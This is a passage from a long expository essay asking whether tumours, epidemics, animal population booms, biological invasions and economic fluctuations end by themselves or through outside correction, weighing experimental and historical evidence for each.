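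But this reply is also a little too convenient, because a defender of the theory can say that any tumour that ignores the immune system must have escaped it. To settle the matter, researchers have to disable immunity in animals that have no visible tumour and have never received a carcinogen. Smyth and Robert Schreiber tried this with mice that had only one working copy of p53, a gene that helps to prevent cancer. Wylie reports that about 60% developed tumours naturally within 750 days. The researchers gave antibodies to the survivors and watched them for another 200 days. On autopsy, they found tumours in 6 of the 25 mice with disabled immunity and in 1 of the 26 controls. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in 20, and similar numbers of mice died in both groups. So immunity probably restrains some spontaneous tumours, but this evidence is much weaker than the experiment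 with the lumps.

Laboratories have disagreed even about chemically induced tumours. In 1974 the immunologist Osias Stutman found that mice born without a thymus, the organ where T cells mature, developed no more of these tumours than normal mice. The result nearly ended the field. These mice turned out to have some T cells and other immune cells, and Stutman had followed them for less time than later researchers did. But in 2004 Qin and Blankenstein again found no difference, in mice with more complete immune defects. Schreiber and Podack could not resolve the dispute because no two studies used the same dose, strain of mouse and injection site. Results from a single laboratory could differ by as much as 35%.

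In each of the four studies that compared doses, immunity made no difference at the highest dose. We would expect this if a large enough dose pushes the cancer past what the immune system can control. The dose at which this happens clearly varies, though. *The impact of regulatory T cells on carcinogen-induced sarcogenesis* used 400 micrograms, 16 times the dose in the 2007 experiment, yet all the mice that lacked interferon gamma had tumours by day 160, while only 70% of the normal mice had them by day 200.

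### A melanoma in a donated kidney

Transplant surgeons give organ recipients drugs that suppress immunity, usually for as long as the organ works, so that the body does not reject it. This comes close to an experiment nobody would run on healthy people, which is to disable the immune system and see whether a cancer appears.

*Fatal melanoma transferred in a donated kidney 16 years after melanoma surgery* (MacKie, Reid and Junor, 2003) describes a woman who received a kidney in May 1998. In November 1999 a routine mammogram showed a nodule in her breast, which doctors diagnosed as breast cancer. She then developed pain and swelling over the new kidney. The cancer was actually melanoma from the donor, who had had a melanoma removed 16 years before the transplant and was believed to be free of cancer. CBS News reported that two patients caught the donor's cancer, and one died while the other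 recovered. The longest interval recorded before this case was eight years. *Transmission of donor melanoma by organ transplantation* has since reported intervals of up to 32 years.

The donor's immune system had plausibly held the melanoma in check, and the recipients' suppressed immune systems could not. But surgeons had also cut each kidney out, cooled it and connected it to another person's blood supply, and any of these steps might have reactivated cells that were dormant for some other reason.

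Restoring immunity doesn't settle the question either. Notify Library's *Case report* describes another patient who received a kidney from a donor with melanoma, and whose doctors then stopped the immunosuppressive drugs. Two weeks later the patient's body began to reject the kidney, and surgeons removed it. It contained a 3-millimetre tumour that was dying at its centre, and two years after the transplant the patient had no sign of cancer. The patient's immune system may well have attacked the tumour, but it was attacking the whole kidney as foreign tissue, and a person's own melanoma would not be foreign in that way.

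### Which cancers rise in transplant recipients

Large registries avoid this problem, because most cancers in recipients arise from their own cells. In the United States, researchers matched the records of 175,732 transplants from 1987 to 2008 with cancer registries. They found 10,656 cancers, about twice as many as expected in the general population. In *Increased cancer risk in kidney transplant patients in Scotland*, Nimmo, Elyan and colleagues (2025) found almost four times as many as expected, partly because they included the common skin cancers, which the American researchers left out and which made up 58% of the Scottish cases.

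Within these totals, the figures for individual cancers differ widely. Researchers in Australia could also see what happened when immunity returned. When a transplanted kidney fails, the patient usually goes back on dialysis and doctors reduce or stop the immunosuppressive drugs. *Effect of reduced immunosuppression after kidney transplant failure on risk of cancer* (van Leeuwen, Webster and colleagues, 2010) followed 8,173 recipients while their transplants worked and after any failure. The table shows the number of cancers divided by the number expected at general-population rates, so 1 means no difference.

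| Cancer | United States, after transplant | Australia, kidney working | Australia, after kidney failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaposi's sarcoma | 61 | 231 | no cases |
| Lip | 17 | 52 | 2.2 |
| Non-Hodgkin lymphoma | 7.5 | 9.7 | 2.1 |
| Melanoma | 2.4 | 2.7 | 0.6 |
| Kidney | 4.6 | 4.9 | 12.4 |
| Lung | 2.0 | 2.1 | 2.6 |
| Prostate | 0.9 | 0.7 | 1.1 |
| Breast | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.5 |

The top four rows show the pattern expected from external correction. These cancers became more common when drugs suppressed immunity and less common when immunity returned. The falls are based on few cases, with only three lymphomas, two melanomas and one lip cancer after the kidney failed, but van Leeuwen and colleagues found that all three falls were larger than chance would readily explain.

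It is less clear what the immune system was correcting. A herpesvirus causes Kaposi's sarcoma, and another virus causes many of the lymphomas in people with weak immunity. T cells may prevent these cancers by controlling the viruses, without having to recognise a tumour. Melanoma has no known viral cause, so it is the best evidence in the table that immunity restrains cancer cells themselves.

Lung and kidney cancers also rose, but did not fall back. Failing kidneys raise the risk of kidney cancer whether or not a patient takes the drugs, so immunity may have little to do with that result. The lung cancer result is harder to explain. Some tumours might already have escaped immune control by the time immunity returned, or smoking and other risks might account for the excess.

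Breast and prostate cancers, two of the most common, did not rise. Deaths follow the same pattern. *Cancer-related mortality among solid organ transplant recipients* pools several studies and finds more than five times the expected deaths from non-Hodgkin lymphoma, but no clear excess from breast or prostate cancer. Doctors often screen patients for cancer before a transplant, and *Pretransplant screening and lower incidence of breast and prostate cancers* (2025) concludes that this probably explains most of the low American figures. Screening is also an external corrector, and it could be hiding a modest rise, so these figures don't show that the immune system does nothing about the two cancers.

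There is also some evidence that immunity can help tumours develop. Ribatti (2016) recounts in *The concept of immune surveillance against tumors* that removing the thymus from newborn mice reduced the number of mammary tumours they later developed, and that restoring their immunity made them susceptible again. This may be because immune cells produce inflammation, which stimulates damaged cells to divide.

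### Other ways a tumour can stay small

Cells also have internal controls. Genes such as p53 can stop a damaged cell from dividing or trigger its programmed death. Both external and internal limits therefore operate in cancer, and a tumour forms only after some of the internal ones have failed.

Cancer cells that have got past these brakes may still stop for reasons unrelated to immunity. In *Sleepyhead, deadly awakening*, Sarkar and Suresh (2025) review research on cells that leave a tumour, settle in another organ and lie dormant there, sometimes until long after treatment seemed to have succeeded. They distinguish single cells that have stopped dividing from small clusters that are held in check by their surroundings. The immune system may restrain a cluster, but so may a poor blood supply, which is a form of self-limitation if the cluster has outgrown that supply.

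Single dormant cells are harder to classify. Many stop dividing because the organ they have reached lacks the growth signals of the original tumour, or because nearby cells release molecules that prevent division. The limit depends on the organ as much as on the cell, but it isn't external correction, because nothing has detected the cell as a threat. Some cells stop dividing because they enter a lasting state called *senescence*. Biologists long regarded this state as permanent, but Sarkar and Suresh cite newer evidence that it can sometimes reverse.

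Most of these stops can be reversed. A starved cluster can grow again once new blood vessels reach it, and a dormant cell can start dividing when the tissue around it changes, even in a patient with a healthy immune system.

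## Do epidemics end by themselves?

An epidemic can end by itself, because a disease that leaves its survivors immune gradually runs out of people to infect. Epidemiologists can calculate how much of a population must be infected before this depletion ends the epidemic. But few societies would accept that level of infection, and many real epidemics stop far below it.

### Running out of people

The calculation starts from the *basic reproduction number*, R0, which *An IDEA for Short Term Outbreak Projection* defines as the average number of people one infected person infects when everyone around them can still catch the disease. If R0 is 2.5, ten cases lead to 25, and those lead to about 63.

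As people recover and become immune, each infected person meets fewer people who can still catch the disease. Once only 40% of the population can still catch it, each case leads on average to 2.5 × 0.4 = 1 new case. This point is called the *herd immunity threshold*. It is reached when a share 1 − 1/R0 of the population has caught the disease, which is 60% here.

The epidemic continues past the threshold. *Mathematical epidemiology of infectious diseases* (2025) points out that many new cases can follow because so many people are already infected. In the standard model, called SIR because it sorts people into susceptible, infected and recovered, the number of people infected at one time peaks at the threshold. *Daily Profile of COVID-19 Infections in Germany, throughout the Pandemic* (2025) gives this peak, as a share of the population, as 1 − (1 + ln R0)/R0, which is 23% for an R0 of 2.5.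 Each of these people will infect slightly fewer than one other person on average, so the number infected falls from then on.

The total number of people who catch the disease follows from a short argument. Let z be the share of the population infected by the end. If each infected person makes 2.5 infectious contacts at random, the average person receives 2.5z of them over the whole epidemic. The chance of receiving none is e^(−2.5z), and the people who receive none are the ones who escape. So 1 − z = e^(−2.5z), or

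z = 1 − e^(−2.5z)

We can solve this by starting with a guess and repeatedly putting the result back into the right-hand side. A guess of 0.6 gives 0.78, 0.78 gives 0.86, and the values settle at 0.89. About 89% of people catch the disease, nearly a third of them after the threshold. *Fundamental Bound on Epidemic Overshoot in the SIR Model* (2023) proves that in this model the overshoot beyond the threshold cannot exceed 29.8% of the population. At an R0 of 2.5 it is 29%, close to that maximum.

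In a city of a million people, about 890,000 would fall ill before the epidemic ended. If the disease killed 1% of them, 8,900 people would die even though the epidemic limited itself as the theory describes.

R0 also depends on how people live. If everyone halved their contacts, it would fall to 1.25, and only about 37% of people would catch the disease. But the other 63% could still catch it. If people went back to their old habits and someone reintroduced the disease, each new case would lead to about 1.6 others, and a second epidemic would begin.

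### What immunity contributes

Epidemics are a mixed case. External correction ends each patient's infection, as with measles, but the epidemic runs out of people to infect only because those who recover become immune.

We can run a removal test on paper. If people recovered without becoming immune, a disease with an R0 of 2.5 would never run out of hosts. In the simplest model, it would settle with 60% of people infected at any given time. If nobody recovered or died, everyone would end up infected.

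We can still reasonably call the epidemic self-limiting when predicting its course in another city, because people there have immune systems too. Expecting the same of a disease that leaves no lasting immunity would be a mistake.

### Smallpox in Norwich

Real epidemics that clearly ended by depletion are harder to find than you would expect from the theory. When Kermack and McKendrick introduced the SIR model in 1927, they compared it with a plague epidemic in Bombay in 1906, and the curve matched well. Olson and Reluga (2024), in *John Cross, epidemic theory, and mathematically modeling the Norwich smallpox epidemic*, explain why this famous match was misleading about the cause. People mainly caught plague from rats, through fleas, rather than from each other, and the disease had been returning with the seasons since at least 1897.

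Olson and Reluga propose the 1819 smallpox epidemic in Norwich as a better example. The local surgeon John Cross recorded 530 deaths over the year, including 3 in January, 156 in June and 1 in December. Of the dead, 477 had been born since the city's previous outbreak, in 1813, so they could not have become immune by surviving it. Cross thought three-quarters of the people who could catch smallpox had done so, and described the epidemic as "expiring, as it were, of starvation".

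Even in this example, external correction probably helped, because Norwich was vaccinating people during the epidemic and paying them to accept. Cross put the number of cases at well over 3,000. From the families Cross treated, Olson and Reluga estimate that up to 13,333 people in the city could have caught the disease. If the true number was close to that, only about a quarter of them did. The SIR model could reproduce the deaths only with values that contradict modern knowledge of smallpox, or if Cross's records contained large errors. A model of people connected in a random network did better.

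Many other outbreaks fade too early for depletion to be the explanation at all, as *An IDEA for Short Term Outbreak Projection* notes.

### Farr's law and the cattle plague

William Farr, who compiled England's statistics on causes of death, studied the smallpox epidemic of 1837 to 1839 and found that deaths rose and fell in a roughly symmetrical, bell-shaped curve, which became known as Farr's law. The weather could not explain the pattern, since smallpox was declining in some districts while it was starting in others. A contemporary review of the *Second Annual Report of the Registrar-General of Births, Deaths, and Marriages*, where Farr published the work, relays the view that epidemics "follow laws of their own".

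Farr's best-known forecast concerned rinderpest, or cattle plague, which reached Britain in 1865. Hall's *The Cattle Plague of 1865* describes a slow initial response. A veterinary surgeon saw the disease in a London dairy on 27 June and a week later consulted James Simonds, a professor at the Royal Veterinary College. Simonds examined the organs of one cow, then another cow at the dairy, but did not recognise the disease. The dairy's owner sent the remaining cows to market or to slaughter. On 24 July the government issued an order about a disorder of uncertain nature, but did not officially recognise cattle plague until 11 August.

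John Gamgee, another veterinary surgeon, had warned in *The Times* in 1863 that the disease might arrive by ship from the Baltic. He identified it at the end of July 1865 and called for slaughter, compensation for owners and a ban on moving cattle. Hall doubts that an earlier diagnosis would have changed much, because supporters of free trade had just won a general election and many people thought bad air caused the disease.

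The first attempts at correction made matters worse. Inspectors could kill diseased cattle without compensating the owners, so owners hid sick animals or sold the herd before reporting the disease. In November the government stopped the slaughter and relied on inconsistent local rules about moving cattle. By Hall's account, new cases were almost doubling every four weeks.

In February 1866 Farr predicted in a letter to the *Daily News* that the plague would soon decline. In four successive four-week periods ending in late January, officials had counted 9,597, 18,817, 33,835 and 47,191 new cases. New cases were still rising, but the growth factor had fallen from 1.96 to 1.80 and then to 1.39. Farr assumed the factor would keep falling, faster each time, and calculated that new cases would drop almost to nothing by June.

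Within days Parliament passed the Cattle Diseases Prevention Act, which required the slaughter of every diseased animal, compensated the owners and severely restricted the movement and import of cattle. The Spectator reported on 24 February that the weekly count had risen by 1,400 to about 18,000. The table compares Farr's forecast with the official returns that Hall gives.

| Farr's four-week period ending | Forecast, average cases per week | Official return, one week near the end of the period |
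|---|---|---|
| 24 February | 10,800 | 17,875 |
| 24 March | 5,500 | 9,388 |
| 21 April | 1,300 | 4,963 |
| 16 June | 4 | 679 |

Farr was right that the plague would soon decline, but it peaked higher and fell more slowly than he forecast, even with the slaughter. Better reporting may explain part of the gap, since owners who could expect compensation had less reason to hide sick cattle. The Medical Officer of Health for Hackney nonetheless thought the deaths matched Farr's curve almost precisely. The officer also had little doubt that prompt slaughter with compensation would have kept the disease from spreading across England.

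The timing partly separates the two explanations. The growth factor was falling before the Act, so the Act cannot have caused that part of the slowdown. Local shortages of healthy cattle, local restrictions and more careful owners are all possible causes.

But the country was not running out of cattle. An estimate at the time was that 420,000 of about 6 million had died, or 7%, and Wales and the Scottish Highlands were almost untouched. Depletion is a better explanation in Cheshire, where between half and two-thirds of the cattle died. In Aberdeenshire, the disease broke out repeatedly and was destroyed each time, according to the Cattle Plague Commission's *Third Report of the Commissioners* (1866), which fits correction much better than depletion.

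The epidemic was probably already slowing when slaughter and the ban on movement ended it, with about 93% of the herd still alive. *The Murrain Now Known As Rinderpest* slightly overstates the effect of the slaughter policy by giving it all the credit and saying it eradicated the disease "within months". Scattered cases continued in London, and the country was not free of the disease until September 1867.

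The Commission also saw that people could act against the plague if it spread by contagion. If it came instead in a wave of poisonous air that rose and ebbed by itself, they would have to bear "what no care can foresee and no art control".

### AIDS in the United States

In 1990 the epidemiologists Dennis Bregman and Alexander Langmuir applied Farr's law to AIDS. In their six years of American data, annual cases rose from 920 in 1982 to 19,333 in 1987. Growth was slowing, and they fitted a bell curve in which each year's growth factor was 0.8647 times the previous year's. This implied a rise of 14% in 1988, a fall of 2% in 1989 and a fall of 15% in 1990. New cases would fall to 921 in 1995, and the whole epidemic would total about 200,000 cases.

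Reported cases passed that total almost at once. *Chronicle of an Epidemic Foretold* gives 230,941 by the end of 1991, and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) had counted 774,467 by the end of 2000. About 258,000 of these came in 1993 to 1995, when the bell curve predicted about 8,000. Officials widened the definition of AIDS in 1993, which explains part of the later excess, but the forecast had failed before then.

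Critics had objected as soon as the forecast appeared. Nishiura (2007), in *Lessons from previous predictions of HIV/AIDS in the United States and Japan*, cites a late-1980s survey that estimated the number of Americans with HIV at about five times the forecast's total number of AIDS cases. Untreated HIV typically takes around ten years to cause AIDS, so most of the people who would become ill over the next decade were already infected. Nishiura thought the deeper fault was that Bregman and Langmuir had not considered why the curve should be bell-shaped.

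The slowdown in the data was probably real. New infections among gay men had fallen considerably from about 1983 to 1985, probably in large part because of safer sex, and forecasters who ignored this predicted too many cases. But a change in one group's behaviour is a poor reason to expect the disease to disappear across the whole country.

Darakjy, Brady and colleagues (2014) applied Farr's law to drug deaths in *Applying Farr's Law to project the drug overdose mortality epidemic*, forecasting that the American overdose death rate would peak in 2016 or 2017. The opioid fentanyl then spread through the drug supply. Wickizer, Goldstein and colleagues (2025), in *The American fentanyl epidemic*, count 2,139 deaths from it in 2012 and 70,813 in 2022. No one could have predicted from the earlier deaths how far a different drug would spread.

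### COVID-19 and the seventy days

Forecasters used the bell curve again in 2020. *COVID-19 pandemic and Farr's law* predicted that cases and deaths worldwide would fall significantly by 10 June. An early and influential model from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation in Seattle also assumed a symmetrical rise and fall. According to *Descriptive understanding and prediction in COVID-19 modelling*, deaths in several places declined more slowly than the model predicted, so it underestimated the total. In *Flattening the curve is flattening the complexity of covid-19*, Boumans (2021) objects that a bell-shaped curve implies a virus obeys only natural laws, whatever people do.

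In April 2020, Isaac Ben-Israel, a former general who chaired Israel's National Council for Research and Development, argued that the COVID-19 epidemic would end by itself. According to the Times of Israel's *Top Israeli prof claims simple stats show virus plays itself out* (2020), he said that new cases peaked after about 40 days and fell almost to zero after 70, whatever measures governments took. He supported social distancing but called closing the economy a mistake. Asked why the virus would follow this pattern, he replied "I have no explanation" and suggested that the climate might be responsible, or that the virus might have its own lifespan. Gabi Barbash, a former head of the health ministry, answered that far more people would have died without the restrictions.

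Ben-Israel cited Taiwan, Singapore and Sweden as countries that had not closed their economies the way Israel had. But Taiwan was tracing contacts and quarantining travellers, and Singapore had closed most workplaces on 7 April, a few days before the broadcast. Even without a lockdown, other external corrections may be slowing an epidemic.

In Asia Times, Ben-Israel predicted that Israel's outbreak would almost disappear within two weeks. The first wave did fade over the following weeks, but too few people had been infected for his theory to be right. *The First Wave of COVID-19 in Israel* gives 15,946 confirmed cases by 30 April, in a country of about 9 million people. Even if the true number was ten times higher, about 98% of Israelis had not caught the virus, so a shortage of hosts did not end the wave.

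Israel then provided something close to a removal test. The government approved a plan to ease the restrictions on 4 May. Cases began rising at the end of the month, a few weeks after it had lifted most of them, and approached 2,000 a day around 22 July. They kept climbing, and Israel began a second national lockdown on 18 September. Daily cases fell steeply in October. The test isn't perfect, since people were probably also becoming less careful on their own, but it rules out the idea that the virus dies out by itself after 70 days.

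Michael Levitt, a Nobel laureate in chemistry, was also optimistic. *Denying the Curve* (Amin, 2020) recounts that he said it would be surprising if more than 10 people died of COVID-19 in Israel. Israel's death toll later passed 1,000.

### Orders and voluntary caution

People who hear that a dangerous disease is spreading often stay at home before anyone tells them to, so lockdowns may not explain all of the decline in the first wave. Studies disagree about how much of it was due to government orders.

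Flaxman, Mishra and colleagues (2020) give a high estimate of the effect of government measures in *Estimating the effects of non-pharmaceutical interventions on COVID-19 in Europe*. They used deaths in 11 European countries to work out how fast the virus had been spreading, and concluded that lockdowns reduced transmission by 81%. They also estimated that all the measures together had prevented about 3.1 million deaths by early May. However, their model allowed transmission to change only when a government introduced a measure, so the estimated effect of a measure would include the effect of people becoming more careful on their own in the same week. The 3.1 million figure also assumes that nobody would have changed their behaviour without the measures, which is unlikely.

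Goolsbee and Syverson (2021) reach a very different conclusion in *Fear, Lockdown, and Diversion*. They used mobile phone records to count visits to American businesses, and compared neighbouring areas whose governments had imposed different rules. Visits fell by 60%, but legal restrictions accounted for only 7 percentage points of the fall. By this estimate, people made most of the change without being ordered to. But the study counted visits rather than infections, and orders may have done more to prevent the crowded gatherings where the virus spreads easily. An order in one county may also have frightened people in the next, which would make orders look less effective than they were.

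The two estimates differ less than they appear to, because they measure different things. Both show that people reduced their contacts in response to the virus, which is the most important point for self-limitation. Voluntary caution is external correction even when no authority directs it, because it comes from people who notice the danger and act against it, and the virus does not carry that caution with it to a new country.

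This kind of correction is also delayed. In Israel, confirmed COVID-19 infections doubled about every three days until late March 2020. Deaths typically come about three weeks after infection, which leaves time for seven doublings. When the first death alarms people, the outbreak may therefore already be more than 100 times larger than it was when the person who died caught the virus. With HIV, the first illness came closer to ten years after infection.

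## What ends population booms in animals and plants?

Voles are small rodents that breed fast, and in northern Europe their numbers rise and crash every three to five years. There are usually 50 to 300 times as many voles at the peak as at the low point. Either predators or hunger could explain the crashes, so ecologists in western Finland fenced the predators out. Korpimäki, Banks and Klemola (2025) review this work, much of which they did themselves, in *Insights From Observations and Large‐Scale Field Experiments on Vole Population Cycles*.

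In spring 1996 the researchers enclosed four one-hectare plots of farmland with wire mesh that ran half a metre into the ground, with netting over the top to keep out birds of prey. Next to each plot they left an open one for comparison. By late summer 1997, the fenced plots held more than 20 times as many voles as the open ones. The following winter, the fenced voles ran out of food and their numbers fell almost to zero.

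Inside the fences, voles had clipped about 90% of the green shoots they could reach, compared with less than 10% in the open plots. They had also killed willows. In the open plots, external correction by predators stopped the population's growth before the voles depleted their food, and kept numbers fairly low. Without predators, the population grew far more and did far more damage to the plants before depletion stopped it.

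The fences also kept voles from leaving, which may have made the overcrowding worse than in open country. Most of the damage was brief. When the researchers put new voles into the grazed enclosures in May 1998, the grass had recovered enough for the newcomers to outnumber the voles in open plots that had never been stripped.

A second experiment, from 1999 to 2001, added winter food to some plots. In the second winter, the extra food prevented a crash in the fenced plots, which is good evidence that hunger had ended the earlier boom. It had no obvious effect in the open plots, where predators could still reach the voles, although there were only two open plots with extra food and two without.

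### Predators that respond late

Researchers also put radio collars on voles in open country and found that predators caused 99% of summer deaths. No vole had obviously starved. Predators killed between 0.5% and 2% of the population per day while it was growing, but 9% per day during the decline, a rate that would kill about 86% of the voles in three weeks. To make up the losses, each surviving female would have needed to produce 11 young every three weeks, about twice the typical litter.

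Predation was heaviest after the peak because the number of least weasels, which hunt mainly voles, lags behind the number of voles by 9 to 12 months. Weasels breed more slowly than voles and don't travel far to find them. Suppose there is one weasel for every 100 voles alive a year earlier, and the voles number 500, 2,000, 4,000 and 400 in successive years. In the second year there are 5 weasels, or one for every 400 voles. In the fourth year there are 40 weasels, or one for every 10 voles. The weasels have little effect on the boom and then make the crash much deeper. Once most of the weasels have starved, the voles can multiply again.

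A correction that arrives late can therefore produce a cycle of booms and crashes. Birds of prey respond faster, because they fly in when voles are plentiful and leave when vole numbers crash. But kestrels and short-eared owls spend the winter elsewhere, so they too can respond most of a year late.

Removing only some predators can make their effect look smaller than it is. In 1992 the researchers trapped least weasels in three unfenced areas and released them far away, but the voles declined anyway. In 1995 they also removed stoats and destroyed the nest sites of birds of prey, and the summer decline did not happen, although it continued in nearby areas they had left alone. The birds had probably kept the decline going in 1992 after the weasels were removed, perhaps by catching more voles when they had fewer weasels to compete with. The two years may have differed in other ways, but a later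 experiment also found that removing both kinds of predator doubled the voles' autumn peak and delayed the decline.

Korpimäki and colleagues conclude that a shortage of winter food may first stop the voles from increasing, which gives predators time to catch up and force numbers down. On this view, the growth ends and the crash begins for different reasons. The evidence for predators is much stronger than for food, since extra winter food seemed to have no effect in the open plots.

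### Hares with more food and fewer predators

Snowshoe hares in the northern forests of Canada and Alaska have a longer population cycle, of about ten years. *Impact of Food and Predation on the Snowshoe Hare Cycle* (Krebs, Boutin and colleagues, 1995) describes an eight-year experiment at Kluane, in the Yukon, in which researchers manipulated both food and predators. They gave hares in some areas unlimited rabbit food all year round. They enclosed one square kilometre of forest with an electric fence that kept out lynx and coyotes but let hares through. Another area of the same size had both the fence and the food. The researchers also fertilised two areas to see whether better plant growth alone would increase the number of hares.

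| Treatment | Hare density during the peak and decline (untreated areas = 1) |
|---|---|
| Fertiliser | about 1 |
| Fence against predators | 2 |
| Extra food | 3 |
| Fence and extra food | 11 |

If the two effects added, the fence would contribute 1 and the food 2 to a baseline of 1, giving a density of 4. If they multiplied, the density would be 2 × 3 = 6. The actual density of 11 is much higher than either.

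This makes it impossible to say how much of the limit on hares was due to predators and how much to food. The difference between an untreated area and one with both treatments is 10 units. If we add the fence first, it adds 1 unit and the food then adds 9, so food seems to explain nearly all of the difference. If we add the food first, it adds 2 units and the fence then adds 8, so predators seem to explain most of it. Neither order is more correct. Asking which single factor ended the boom assumes that each has a fixed share, but here each factor's share depends on the other factor.

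The exact figures are somewhat uncertain. In *Using experimentation to understand the 10-year snowshoe hare cycle*, Krebs, Boonstra and Boutin (2018) explain that density rose in the fed areas largely because hares moved in from outside, so feeding a whole forest would probably have a smaller effect. The researchers could afford only one area with the fence alone and one with both treatments, so unknown differences between the sites may have contributed to the result. They were also puzzled that food mattered so much, because they had found no sign of a winter food shortage in the untreated areas.

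### Evidence against predators

Feeding tripled the number of hares but did not prevent the decline. In an earlier cycle, the researchers cut down spruce and aspen trees so that hares could eat the branches, and the fed population declined along with the unfed ones. These results are evidence against hunger as the main cause of the decline. However, *Understanding the Snowshoe Hare Cycle through Large-scale Field Experiments* reports that predators quickly moved into the fed plots in the early experiments, which could have cancelled out any benefit from the extra food.

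Ginzburg and Krebs (2015) argue in *Mammalian cycles* that the fenced hares reached much higher numbers but still rose and fell on the usual schedule, and that no experiment had yet abruptly stopped a population cycle. The hare cycle also lasts about ten years whether the main predators are lynx, foxes or great horned owls. Ginzburg and Krebs suggest that the timing comes from within the population, because mothers in poor condition have offspring in poor condition, so the effects of crowding last for generations. Predators would then affect how high a boom goes but not how often booms happen.

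Another test uses timing. If predators cause the decline, their numbers should lag behind those of their prey by more than a quarter of the cycle. For hares, a quarter of the cycle is two and a half years, but lynx lag by only about one year. The test gives more support to predators as the cause in Finland, where a quarter of the three-year vole cycle is nine months and weasels lag by nine to twelve months.

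The other arguments are weaker than they look. Hares can have the same cycle with different predators if one predator takes the place of another. The fence at Kluane did not keep out birds of prey, and many radio-collared hares wandered outside it and were killed. In the area with both treatments, enough hares survived to keep the population at its normal peak density long after numbers elsewhere had crashed. The University of British Columbia's *Arctic stakeout yields hare-raising results* attributes 83% of the deaths of collared hares between 1989 and 1993 to predators and 9% to starvation.

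In the 2018 review, Charles Krebs, who worked on all of these hare studies, again argued that predators were the main cause of the decline. The review attributes even the fall in births to chronic stress from being chased, which mothers pass on to their young. If this is right, hares can be in poor condition long after the predators have gone, and the decline will look as if it came from within the population even though predators started it.

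Some researchers still think that voles and lemmings limit themselves. Levay, Nasser and colleagues (2024), in *Lemming and Vole Cycles*, propose that crowding causes inherited changes in gene activity, until the animals breed less and the population collapses. They point out that removing predators and disease and supplying plenty of food has not eliminated the cycles. But they acknowledge that there is no conclusive evidence for an internal cause, and the Finnish experiments give some reason to doubt one, because voles caught after a crash bred well as soon as they were behind a fence.

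### Invasive species that collapse

A species that arrives in a new country sometimes multiplies enormously and then becomes scarce. Ecologists disagree about how common such collapses are. *Boom-bust dynamics in biological invasions* (Strayer, D'Antonio and colleagues, 2017) quotes one authority who calls them "not common" and another who calls them a "common dynamic". Popular books often present these collapses as nature restoring its balance, which, if true, would be a good reason to leave invaders alone.

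Strayer and colleagues found 56 papers on booms and busts in invasive species. Only 31 used a quantitative criterion to show that a bust had happened. Just 16 (29%) demonstrated the cause, while 35 offered a hypothesis and 5 gave no cause.

Many of the collapses may also be smaller than they seem. Researchers usually measure a bust by comparing the highest count with the lowest one after it. Suppose a population stays at about 1,000 but the yearly counts vary between 700 and 1,300. If the highest count comes first, this method gives a fall of 46% even though the population has not declined. In computer simulations, Strayer and colleagues found that the method often produced false busts, especially in noisy data. Short records make such errors more likely, and about 40% of the studies covered ten years or less. Three years of data on Finnish voles could easily look like a single boom followed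 by a permanent collapse.

Genuine collapses have different causes. In the Yangtze estuary, an invasive cordgrass spread for about five years, then declined as it trapped sediment and raised the ground beyond the reach of the tides. This is self-limitation, because the plant ruined its own habitat. By contrast, zebra mussels have often declined in North America because a related invader, the quagga mussel, displaced them. In much of the Great Lakes, this displacement left more invasive mussels than before and increased the harm to other species.

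Other invaders declined because people poisoned them, harvested them or imported their natural enemies. Human control was shown to be the cause in a larger share of cases than the other explanations were. These cases belong in any count of collapses, but a manager can't learn from them what happens if nobody acts.

A corrector, such as a predator, can also kill more of a population without reducing its size. In the Hudson River, the yearly death rate of zebra mussels rose from 46% to more than 99% over 20 years, partly because blue crabs were eating more of them. Enough young mussels arrived to replace the dead, so the population did not fall.

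A manager tempted to wait would therefore need evidence about what is likely to stop this particular invader and how far it will spread first, not just the average history of past invaders. Waiting for a bust is also slow, because confirming one usually takes several years of data. Strayer and colleagues consider it "particularly unwise" to do nothing in the expectation that harmful invaders will soon disappear.

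### The prickly pear in Australia

Australia's prickly pear is probably the best-known invasive species that people stopped with an insect. Settlers were planting this American cactus as a hedge by 1839. It covered about 4 million hectares of Queensland by 1900 and had overrun 24.3 million hectares of Queensland and New South Wales by the mid-1920s, an area roughly the size of the United Kingdom. Landowners slashed and burned it with little success, and the poisons that worked contained arsenic.

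In 1926 officials began releasing *Cactoblastis cactorum*, a moth whose caterpillars eat prickly pear from the inside. According to the National Museum of Australia's *Prickly pear eradication*, an estimated 80% of the infested land in Queensland and 50 to 60% in New South Wales was clear by 1933. UC Riverside reports that almost 90% of the original stands of the two main species had been destroyed by 1934. Bacteria helped to rot the plants after entering through wounds the caterpillars had made. Cochineal insects, which officials had introduced earlier, also contributed more than is usually recognized.

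The cactus still had suitable land when it collapsed. It was spreading in the 1920s, and after the first collapse it grew back in some places, where officials released more moth eggs. The timing also suggests that the moth caused the collapse, since the cactus had spread for more than 80 years and then collapsed within about seven years of the moth's release. The moth was a very effective external correction, but it came after the cactus had made an enormous area of land unusable.

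It also took more than 200 workers, who helped distribute the moth and pinned its eggs onto the plants so that the caterpillars would hatch on their food. When South Africa released the same moth in large numbers between 1933 and 1941, it did less damage to the prickly pears there. The main target was a different species of cactus, and baboons, rodents and other insects ate many of the moths. In Australia, the moth had few natural enemies.

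## What ends financial panics and outbreaks of crime?

Economists have disagreed about what causes booms and slumps. On one view, a market economy settles down if left alone and fluctuates only because outside events disturb it. On the other, it tends to run out of control, and institutions contain it. *Market Processes and Thwarting Systems* (Ferri and Minsky, 1991) describes both views and defends the second. It calls these institutions *thwarting systems*, a term that covers any custom, rule or policy that keeps prices, wages or incomes away from where self-interest alone would take them. Examples include a central bank that lends to failing banks and a national understanding about pay rises. The central bank is an external corrector, but the pay understanding works without anyone having to detect a problem.

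A long calm can occur because an economy stabilizes itself or because governments and central banks stabilize it. Ferri and Minsky recall that when no severe slumps appeared after the 1950s, economists lost interest in theories of unstable economies and came to see calm as the natural state. But governments had become much larger, and central banks stood ready to lend in a crisis, so calm was also to be expected if economies need outside correction.

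### How an unstable economy can look calm

In Ferri and Minsky's account, businesses borrow to buy equipment that takes many years to pay for itself, and nobody knows what profits those years will bring. Owners and bankers therefore judge by how business has been going. Good years encourage them to invest, which makes the next year better, and bad years have the opposite effect. Such an economy should break down from time to time, but it rarely does so completely, so Ferri and Minsky conclude that something interrupts the process.

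They illustrate this with a model that Paul Samuelson published in 1939 and that John Hicks and Minsky later extended. In a version with made-up numbers, people spend 80% of any change in last year's income, and firms invest 1.2 times the latest change in income. If y is the gap between output and its normal level, in per cent, then

y(this year) = 0.8 × y(last year) + 1.2 × [y(last year) − y(the year before)]

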